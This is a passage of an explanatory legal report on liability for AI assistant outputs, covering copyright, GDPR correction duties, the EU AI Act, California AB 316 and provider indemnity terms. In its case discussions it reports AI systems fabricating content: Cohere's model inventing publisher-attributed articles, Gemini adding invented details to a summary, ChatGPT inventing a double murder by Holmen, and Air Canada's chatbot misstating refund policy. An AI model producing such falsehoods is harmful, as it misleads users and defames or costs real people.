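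## Copyright in documents a user uploads or a system retrieves

The trade magazine's publisher can prove copying much more easily if the article was in the context, because anyone can compare the summary with the uploaded file or the retrieved page. The provider is then more likely to argue that somebody else did the copying. That argument is much stronger if the consultant uploaded the article than if the assistant found it.

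A person who copies, distributes or displays a protected work without permission is directly liable. In the United States, this is true even if they didn't know the work was protected. A person sufficiently involved in somebody else's infringement is secondarily liable, and in those cases courts do consider what the person intended or gained.

### Whose act makes the copy

American courts use the volitional-conduct test to decide who directly infringed a copyright. The defendant must have done something that caused the copying, beyond owning the machine that made the copy. The test comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a critic of Scientology posted the church's texts to an online discussion group. Netcom's computers copied the posts automatically, as they did every message, and the judge refused to hold Netcom directly liable.

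In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied the test to a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision ran on its own computers. Customers chose a programme and Cablevision's system recorded it. The court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers and held that the customers made the recordings.

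An AI assistant does more than a photocopier, because it determines the wording of the answer and often which documents to use. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction in his 2014 dissent in *ABC v. Aereo*, a case about streamed television. He wrote that a video-on-demand service, like a photocopier, responds automatically to its customers, but it chooses the films on offer. An assistant that searches the web looks more like that service than like Cablevision's recorder.

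### An infringing file from the user

Suppose a colleague gives the consultant a pirated PDF of a $2,000 market study, and the consultant uploads it, creating a new copy on the provider's server. Under the Cablevision ruling, the consultant made that copy, because the consultant chose the file and the provider's system stored it automatically. The provider probably can't tell a pirated PDF from a purchased one.

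The provider may have a second defence for the stored file. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects a company from damages over material it stores at a user's direction, if the company meets conditions such as removing the material promptly after a valid notice. It is less clear that this covers the assistant's answer, which the user never stored.

If a consultant uploads a study and asks the assistant to reproduce chapter three, the consultant has specified exactly what to copy, and the provider can plausibly argue that its role was like a photocopier's. That argument is weaker if the consultant asks an open question about the market and receives four pages of the study word for word, because the consultant didn't ask for the study's wording.

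### Secondary liability after Cox v. Sony

The study's publisher would often prefer to sue the provider, which has more money than the consultant and could stop the copying for all its users. Until March 2026, the publisher could argue that the provider was liable for contributing to infringement it knew about. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that argument in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

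Cox sold internet access to millions of households, some of which shared pirated music. An agent for record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about infringing subscribers, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

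Cox had done neither. The Court reasoned that Cox hadn't encouraged piracy and that internet access has substantial lawful uses, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of secondary liability available.

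An assistant that summarises documents also has many lawful uses. If the study's publisher writes to tell the provider that consultants are uploading pirated copies, the letter won't by itself make the provider liable for what those consultants do. In defamation, by contrast, Starbuck's letters to Google may turn out to be the best evidence in the case. A provider would be at greater risk of liability if it advertised its assistant as a way to avoid paying for market research, because that could count as inducement.

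The Cox ruling has already affected several AI cases. By July 2026, a group of publishers suing the AI company Cohere had dropped their contributory claim, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) predicts that most similar claims will end the same way. The image generator Midjourney argues that Cox defeats film studios' contributory claim against it because they have no evidence that it encouraged users to copy (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). But a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived a motion to dismiss (Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox*).

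Copyright owners can still sue for vicarious liability, which applies to a defendant that profited directly from infringement it could have controlled. In the Cox case, the appeals court rejected this claim because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they pirated music, and the Supreme Court didn't review that ruling. An AI provider that charges a flat monthly subscription could make the same argument.

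The volitional-conduct test matters more after Cox. If the consultant made the copy, the provider will usually not be liable at all. If the provider made it, the publisher doesn't have to prove knowledge or intent, and the provider's main remaining defence is fair use.

### A lawful copy and a request for a summary

Now suppose the consultant subscribes to the trade magazine, uploads one article and asks for a half-page summary. The upload is still a copy, and the subscription terms may forbid it. But the consultant has a respectable fair use argument, having paid for the article and copied it privately to analyse it.

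The summary itself might not copy anything that copyright protects. The magazine's copyright covers its wording and any original selection or arrangement of material, but not the fact that the supplier closed two factories. The assistant can report the closures in new words even if the magazine spent months uncovering them.

The risk grows as the summary gets longer and closer to the original. Judge Stein's ruling on *A Game of Thrones* suggests that detailed summaries are risky, though a novel contains far more invention than a news report. A summary that follows the magazine's article paragraph by paragraph and keeps its best phrases is also risky. The publisher loses very little if the consultant reads the summary and deletes it. But if the consultant sends it to forty clients who would otherwise have subscribed, the fair use argument largely fails, and sending it is the consultant's own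 act.

The provider can argue that it did what a paying user asked with a document the user chose, but it can't make that argument when its own system chose the document.

### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

In February 2025, a group of news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in New York over its Command family of models. Command can use RAG to find articles and build answers from them. The publishers gave 75 examples of allegedly infringing answers. They alleged that 50 contained verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase.

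One user asked Cohere's Command model to explain "the unknowability of the undecided voter". The answer allegedly copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. The phrase would have helped a search engine find the article, but the user named neither the magazine nor the writer. Cohere would struggle to compare that user to a Cablevision customer who picked a programme to record.

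With RAG off, by contrast, Command allegedly often made up the article a user asked for and put the publisher's name on it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*. In one of the publishers' examples, a request for a Guardian article about survivors of the Nova music festival massacre in Israel produced an account that mixed in a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

Switching retrieval off is a form of the rerun test, so this contrast helps show where the text came from. If Command reproduces an article word for word with RAG on and fabricates a replacement with RAG off, the wording probably came from the retrieved page, not the weights. The legal claim also differs, because a fabricated article copies none of the publisher's writing. The publishers sued over those outputs under trademark law, for attaching their names to text they hadn't written.

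Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the trademark claims, the secondary liability claims and the copyright claim over summaries, but not the direct claim over verbatim copies. She denied the entire request on 13 November 2025.

Cohere argued that Command's summaries put abstracted facts into new sentences. McMahon agreed that nobody owns the facts, but found that the publishers had plausibly alleged copying of more than facts, including an article's organisation, style and even punctuation. Cohere also cited *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, a Second Circuit case about English abstracts of Japanese business news, to argue that copying about 20% of an article generally isn't enough to infringe. McMahon answered, in extracts published in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss*, that the Second Circuit had expressly declined to set any such threshold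 because a word count alone can't establish infringement.

The ruling supports the trade magazine less than the phrase "substitutive summaries", the publishers' name for summaries that replace the original, might suggest. McMahon relied on examples that were nearly identical to the articles, so she did not need to decide whether a genuine half-page summary infringes. She was also assuming that the publishers' allegations were true.

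McMahon ruled more favorably for the publishers on the tests they had run. Cohere objected that the publishers' investigators had broken its terms of service to get the outputs, which no genuine user would do. She held that this was no reason to dismiss the claim. Outsiders cannot see infringement inside a private chat, and courts routinely accept evidence from a copyright owner's investigators. A jury may still want to know whether ordinary users receive similar answers.

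On trademark, McMahon thought readers might believe the fabricated articles came from the publishers, especially since the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. Readers who know about such deals have a reason to trust a publisher's name in a chatbot's answer.

McMahon also allowed the contributory claim, on the ground that Cohere knew or had reason to know of infringement by its users. The Cox decision has since removed that basis, and the publishers have dropped the claim. The copyright case now centres on the direct claim. Motions for summary judgment are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

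### The suits against Perplexity

The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that Perplexity copies their articles into its retrieval database, then copies them again, in full or in part, in its answers. They also accuse it of attributing invented passages to their newspapers. They cite Perplexity's advertising slogan "Skip the Links" as evidence that its answers are meant to replace their articles.

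Perplexity can't easily blame users for the copying of articles into its database. It fills the database before anyone asks a question, so no user has chosen the article. Whether users are responsible for copying in the answers is more debatable, particularly if the user asked for a specific article. Britannica's complaint includes an example of an answer that gave Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" word for word. The two kinds of copying also require different evidence, which helps explain why Britannica wanted both snapshots of the database and logs of the answers.

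No court has ruled on the merits in the main Perplexity suits. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California, and the later orders on logs and snapshots concern evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) still listed the case as pending in July 2026. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025, and CNN's suit was on the list by the end of August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

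Perplexity's best defence may be fair use, but retrieval is harder to defend than training. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the companies won on training partly because no infringing text had reached users. Perplexity shows its answers to users, often on the day the source article appears. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office suggested that RAG is less likely to be transformative, a quality that favours fair use, when its purpose is to summarise the retrieved works.

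### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court arose after someone asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise a news article. The article appeared on one of Like Company's Hungarian websites, which rely on advertising and have no paywall. Published in July 2023, it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

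In Gemini's summary, the plan involved a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The summary also included critics' fears for the dolphins and the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these details were in the article. The dimensions and volume are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) nevertheless describes the summary as an accurate account of the article's key information.

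#### How Gemini produced the answer

The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both training and answers, although it was unclear which was relevant to the dolphin article. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* argues that Gemini almost certainly worked from the live article. The prompt identified the website, and Google had explained that the chatbot draws on the Google Search database. Google also said that it can display a modified version of an article if the user has supplied the original.

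At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked whether Google accepted that a model might memorise text. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can completely rule this out but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced the articles, according to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News.

Gemini could also have invented a plausible summary without opening the article, because the prompt already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake. ChatGPT did much the same when Riehl gave it a link it couldn't read. The imaginary pool fits this explanation well. A log of what Gemini retrieved would help to show whether it opened the article.

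Szpunar presumed that the chatbot had used Like Company's articles to answer users, so he concentrated on retrieval. On the hypothetical training questions, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. This view is more favourable to providers than the Munich court's in the GEMA cases.

#### The Advocate General's test

Like Company relies on a right that the EU created in 2019, which lets press publishers control how online services use their publications. This right is separate from copyright in the articles, which Like Company doesn't claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises Szpunar's advice that the right protects the form in which a publication presents the news, not the news itself.

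On his test, a chatbot can infringe the right in two ways. One is by accessing an article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. This concerns the technical copies the system makes while fetching the page, so a publisher could win even if the answer contained only facts. The other is by giving an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Paraphrasing doesn't automatically avoid this. If the chatbot's answers repeatedly reuse the article in a recognisable way, the provider is generally also making the article available to the public, which is a further infringement.

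Szpunar would hold the provider responsible, even though the user wrote the prompt, if such use is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider hasn't taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively. The second condition resembles one in a 2021 judgment about YouTube's responsibility for users' videos. This condition gives European providers a reason to install filters, which American providers have had less reason to do since Cox.

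According to Rijo, the dolphin summary would probably pass this test. Like Company had no paywall, and Gemini invented the pool rather than copying someone's description of one. Removing the facts given in the prompt and the details Gemini invented leaves very little in the answer that could have come from the article. Szpunar also thought that Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

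Szpunar did reject Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online without a paywall implicitly agrees to their use by chatbots. One reason was that Google uses the same bots to index pages for its search engine and to collect them for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks those bots may also disappear from search results.

Many publishers try to block bots with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages bots should not visit, but bots can ignore it. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), the court in an American case against OpenAI held that such a file is not a technical protection measure. Szpunar mentions robots.txt among the measures designed to block bots, but his test requires the measure to be effective, and publishers and providers will disagree about whether a file that bots can ignore is effective.

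#### Objections to deciding the case

The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the judges to be cautious before Szpunar gave his opinion. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* accepts that Like Company's complaint is plausible but calls the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky". The scholars worry that if the judges misdescribe a fast-moving technology, they could set rules that affect far more than this one chatbot. They argue that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while questions about creators' consent and share of the revenue remain unresolved.

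Szpunar's approach answers part of this objection, since he advises the judges not to rule on training, but it leaves open what Gemini did with the dolphin article. The judges could adopt his test and let the Hungarian court apply it, but that court would still need evidence on whether Gemini opened the page.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion from the publishers' side. Szpunar wrote that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while Google can use another newspaper. Szpunar's own point about shared bots supports this criticism, because a right to refuse is of little use to a small website if refusing means readers can't find it.

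The judges were still deliberating after the opinion came out in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Their ruling may also affect uploaded documents, because one of the Hungarian court's questions covers instructions that contain a publication's text as well as those that refer to it. If the consultant pastes in the magazine article, the provider hasn't bypassed any paywall, so only the wording of the model's answer would matter. The provider would have a better argument that the consultant did the copying.

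### Ultraman and images that users upload for training

Users can also supply material to change a model. A Chinese case involved low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on for a large image model on a modest set of pictures. Anyone who loads the add-on can then generate new pictures of the same character or in the same style. The uploaded pictures start as user documents, but what the system learns from them is stored in the add-on's weights, where people who never saw the originals can use it.

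A platform in Hangzhou let users train add-ons on pictures they uploaded and share the add-ons with others. Some users did this with pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and other users could then generate pictures of him. The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued the platform. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in 2024 that the platform hadn't infringed directly, because users had uploaded the pictures and trained the add-ons. But it held the platform liable for assisting them and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, roughly $4,000. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision on 30 December 2024.

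The judges considered how famous Ultraman was, how easily the platform could have noticed the infringing pictures, how it made money from the service and what it could have done to prevent infringement. They concluded that it should have known about the infringement and had failed to take reasonable steps against it. The platform could be liable without intending the infringement.

An American court would probably have decided the secondary claim differently after Cox, because people can use such a platform to train add-ons on their own drawings and photographs. The rights holder would need evidence that the platform promoted the Ultraman add-ons or built the service for copying. It could also argue that the platform itself made each picture when its computers ran the add-on. That argument would be strongest if the platform put Ultraman on its home page and weakest if a user trained a private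 add-on and asked for the character by name.

Earlier that year, another Chinese court, the Guangzhou Internet Court, had held an AI company directly liable for pictures of the same character. Users typed requests for Ultraman into the company's website, which relied on another company's model. They hadn't uploaded any pictures of him, so the company couldn't attribute his appearance to material its users had supplied. The court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, even though it had only deployed the model.

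## Duties to check, correct and warn

A company can be liable for a wrong answer even if the answer doesn't defame anyone or copy anything. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying their ticket, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused.

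In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was a customer.

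Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Nobody traced the error to its source, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have garbled the web page, repeated an old policy or followed a badly written script. Air Canada was responsible for the answer whichever happened, but evidence of the source might still have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care, or recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

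Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that did produce its terms might succeed. After losing money by relying on a false summary, the consultant could make a similar claim against the firm that sold the vetting tool. The director neither bought the tool nor relied on it, so could not make that claim.

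### Controllers and processors

The director has other rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, including false information. The supplier can't use these rights because it is a company.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller has to keep the data accurate and answer requests to correct or erase it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions under rules very similar to the GDPR, points out in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) that "controller" and "processor" don't match "provider" and "deployer".

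A provider is generally the controller of its training data, because it decides what to collect and what to use it for. It keeps that role if it hires another firm to collect web pages on its instructions, according to the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators. If the provider obtains a ready-made collection instead, each company is normally responsible for its own part. So the provider can't answer a complaint about training by referring the director to the firm that collected the pages.

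The roles usually change when the consultancy uploads the supplier report under a business contract. The consultancy is the controller because it decides why it needs the report and what to ask. A provider that only follows the consultancy's instructions is a processor. If the provider also trains a model on the report for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that training.

In an EDPS example, an EU institution builds a recruitment tool on a company's language model and sells the tool to a second institution. The buyer enters its applicants' files and writes the prompts, so it is the controller for that use. The seller can't see the files and is responsible only for developing the tool.

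The director should therefore write to the consultancy about the report and to the provider about the weights. Responsibility for retrieved pages is harder to assign, because the consultancy asks the question but the provider's system may choose the page. A deployer can't ignore the weights altogether. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* notes that regulators may act against a deployer that failed to assess whether a model's developer had processed personal data unlawfully.

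### Correcting a file and correcting weights

The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. The EDPB applies the accuracy duty to a model's output as well as to the data that went into it. The director can therefore object to a false claim of a conviction in the summary wherever it came from, but its source determines what else needs correcting.

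If the accusation is in the report, the consultancy can correct or delete its copy and tell the provider to delete any other copy. A director who plans to sue should first ask for restriction, which preserves the data but limits its use, because correcting or deleting the report could destroy the best evidence.

The EDPS describes an institution that uses AI to summarise job applications. Staff check that the candidates' documents are up to date, then compare every summary with them. This comparison would also catch a conviction that the model had added to the supplier report, but not one that the report's writer had invented.

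Weights are much harder to correct. The EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Its earlier *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) explains that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. If someone could obtain personal data from the model by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model isn't anonymous. Regulators have to decide whether each model is anonymous case by case.

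According to the EDPS, a controller must alter a model trained on disputed data only if the model contains the data or can be used to infer it. Such a model may need retraining. The EDPS doubts that removing one person's data from a huge training set would make the model noticeably worse, and sees the technical and computing work as the main difficulty.

In practice, a person may get much less than retraining. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) closed one complaint as settled after an AI company searched its training data for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. A search like that could miss a newspaper article that named the director without giving an email address, and filtering future training data doesn't change a model already in use.

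If the model invented the conviction, a search of the training data would find no false text to erase. The director can still demand that the provider stop producing the claim.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting these limits but objects that it hasn't always adjusted its requirements to fit them. The guidelines may change, since the public consultation closed only on 30 October 2026. They recommend that providers publish, where possible, a searchable list of the websites they collected, with dates. The director could then check whether the provider had collected pages from a particular newspaper's site, although this wouldn't prove that an article there had caused the accusation.

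### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated an answer in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had accused him of a crime. On 20 March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

ChatGPT's story correctly gave Holmen's home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one. Those details may have come from a training text about him, or some may have been correct by chance. The complaint leaves this open because its legal argument is only that OpenAI produced inaccurate personal data about him.

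The origin matters more for the remedies noyb requested. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, which remained in a saved conversation, and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it would answer accurately. Neither deleting the conversation nor adding web search would change the model's weights, though noyb acknowledged that a newer version of ChatGPT with search might be less likely to repeat the story.

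OpenAI had warned users that output might not accurately reflect real people. Similar warnings helped it defeat Walters's defamation claim, but noyb treats this one as an admission that OpenAI can't meet the accuracy requirement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, noyb's lawyer also argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. That seems right for correction, because a warning leaves the false statement in place. It is harder to say which steps are "reasonable" when nobody can reliably edit a single claim out of the model's weights.

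No regulator has answered that question in this case. The Irish authority took over as lead regulator by June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending about 20 months after filing.

Regulators can fine a company that trained a model on unlawfully processed data, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. But on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* describes it as the only such fine in Europe.

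### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, but it doesn't give the director a general right to have a false sentence corrected. The providers' duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that its AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

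Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In the code's copyright chapter, published by the European Commission, signatories promise technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and to give copyright owners a way to complain about broken commitments.

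The code's requirements therefore depend on where a copied passage came from. If the consultant's summary contains three paragraphs of a trade magazine article that the model memorised, the promised safeguards should have stopped them. If the consultant uploaded the article and asked for those paragraphs, the code requires only that the provider's terms forbid infringement. Signatories also agree to respect paywalls and robots.txt when they collect pages for training, but that promise may not cover a page that an assistant fetches to answer one question.

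COMMUNIA (2025) points out that the final code dropped a measure aimed at memorisation inside the model. A provider that only filters its outputs can therefore follow the code and still infringe copyright under the Munich court's reasoning in the OpenAI case. The code states that following it doesn't amount to complying with copyright law.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the changes delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The main dates, including those listed in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, are now:

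| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and the requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on content from generative systems already on the market before August, and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |

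The chatbot notice would barely help the consultant, who already knows an AI wrote the summary but needs to know which sentences came from the report.

The ban on sexual images applies even when a user supplies the original photograph. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it covers systems designed to make such images, and other systems if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. xAI could therefore no longer defend itself to an EU regulator simply by blaming the users who asked Grok to undress women. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

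### California's AB 316

California has ruled out an argument much like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't claim as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to the provider, the deployer and the consultant. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes it as a simple guardrail that should last as the technology changes.

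Baker Botts calls AB 316 "narrow but targeted". The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets a defendant dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence of someone else's fault, and the plaintiff must still prove a case. Walters would probably have lost under AB 316 too, because the judge didn't base the ruling on ChatGPT's autonomy.

Evidence of where an output came from matters more under this rule. A provider that finds the fraud accusation in the uploaded report can blame the report's writer, and perhaps the consultant who passed it on. A provider whose model invented the accusation has no other author to blame. It can argue that it couldn't have foreseen this falsehood, but its own warnings that models make things up would weaken the argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a different approach to some harms from defective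 software.

### Matching the remedy to the origin

| Origin | Main remedy | Who can apply it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User document | Correct or delete the file | User or deployer, with the provider's help | Saved chats, logs and summaries already sent |
| Retrieved document | Block the page or get it corrected | Whoever runs the search, or the page's author | Stored copies and other pages with the same claim |
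| Weights | Filter outputs, train further or retrain | Provider, though a deployer can filter its own product | With a filter, the content in the weights |
| Fabrication | Filter outputs and check them against sources | Provider or deployer | New false claims in different words |

Deleting a file that contains an accusation is quick, but it keeps the accusation out of the model's output only if the model has no other source for it. If the model also learned it from an old newspaper article in its training data, the accusation may return in the next summary. Blocking a web page may also fail if other sites repeat the story.

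An output filter is the fastest way to stop a model from repeating content it learned in training, since retraining can take months. The IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* reports that the EDPB expects companies to update such filters after release to deal with sensitive data. A filter can recognise three copied paragraphs fairly easily because the words are fixed, but a false accusation can be worded in countless ways. A filter broad enough to catch every version might also block true statements about the director or about a namesake who really was convicted.

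Retraining without the newspaper article would remove that source, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing a conviction. If the user has supplied a report, comparing each summary with it is more useful for catching claims that appear in no source. If the model keeps confusing two people, the deployer can distinguish them in its hidden instructions, though this will protect only people who use that deployer's product.

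The director often won't know where the accusation came from when the first letters go out. It makes sense not to wait for proof before asking the consultancy to restrict and correct its files, and the provider to block any offending page and filter the accusation. Whoever makes the change should then rerun the prompt several times, with web search on and off, to check that the accusation has gone.

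## What providers' terms say about inputs and outputs

If the trade magazine's publisher wins damages from the consultancy, the consultancy may be able to recover some of the money from the AI provider. Business contracts for AI services usually include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's legal costs and damages for certain claims. Providers generally cover claims about copying that comes from the model, while customers remain responsible for what they upload. The publisher can sue the consultancy either way, but who ends up paying can depend on whether the passage came from the model or from an uploaded document.

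### Business terms

OpenAI promises in its Services Agreement to cover claims that the service itself infringes somebody's rights, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add coverage for output. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement, shows that a version dated 1 January 2026 replaced the May 2025 version. OpenAI kept the May 2025 wording of its own indemnity in an agreement for US federal agencies dated 30 April 2026.

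Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover training data and output in a single clause, while Google Cloud offers a separate indemnity for each. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes a promise to defend customers against certain claims about output. Anthropic's terms were still dated 17 June 2025 in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

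| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Agreement of May 2025, Service terms of 13 November 2026 | 17 June 2025 | Output clause from before 29 May 2026 | Summary from 2023, with later changes |
| Rights to use inputs | Customer warrants them | Customer warrants them | Customer must obtain any consents | Customer must have them |
| Ownership of outputs | Customer | Customer | Google claims none | Customer |
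| Claims about training | Covered if "the Services infringe" | Covered | Covered | Outside this commitment |
| Claims about outputs | Covered for API, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | Covered for paid use | Covered for paid use of listed services | Covered for listed products |
| Customer's files | No cover if the customer had no right to use them | No cover to the extent the claim arises from them | No cover if the customer lacked rights to data used to customise a model | No cover |
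| Modified outputs | No cover | No cover to the extent the claim arises from the change | No cover | No cover |
| Disabled filters | No cover | No specific exclusion | No cover | No cover |
| Knowing infringement | No cover | No cover | No cover | No cover |

Amazon Web Services announced a similar promise in November 2023 for output from its own models, with an exclusion for infringing inputs.

An input warranty is a promise that the customer has the right to submit a file. If an employee uploads a pirated market study, the consultancy breaks that promise even if its managers didn't know. The customer's ownership of the output is limited because OpenAI and Anthropic transfer only the rights they have in it, "if any". If the output includes three paragraphs that belong to a trade magazine, the providers have no rights in those paragraphs to transfer.

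OpenAI's output indemnity covers "Enterprise" customers, a term that includes users of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare but not ChatGPT Business, the plan a small consultancy may well be on. The main agreement doesn't protect Business customers against claims over outputs either, because it excludes claims arising from "Customer Content", which includes both inputs and outputs.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly covered the data OpenAI used to train its models. The May 2025 agreement mentions only claims that the services infringe. A customer could argue that this wording includes claims about copies in the weights, as in the GEMA cases, but would not have needed that argument under the older wording.

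Microsoft's promise depends heavily on how the customer sets up the product. For services with adjustable instructions or safety systems, the customer must have implemented every safeguard that Microsoft's documentation requires. Copilot products with fixed safety systems don't have this condition. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which advises Microsoft's customers, expected few of them to meet the conditions. SAMexpert reports that until June 2026 Microsoft's terms expressly listed Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, as a covered product.

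Providers' terms change often, so a customer should save the chat and the version of the terms in force on the day of the output. Anthropic's changes don't apply retroactively. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't materially reduce its output indemnity without their written agreement.

### Pages the system retrieves

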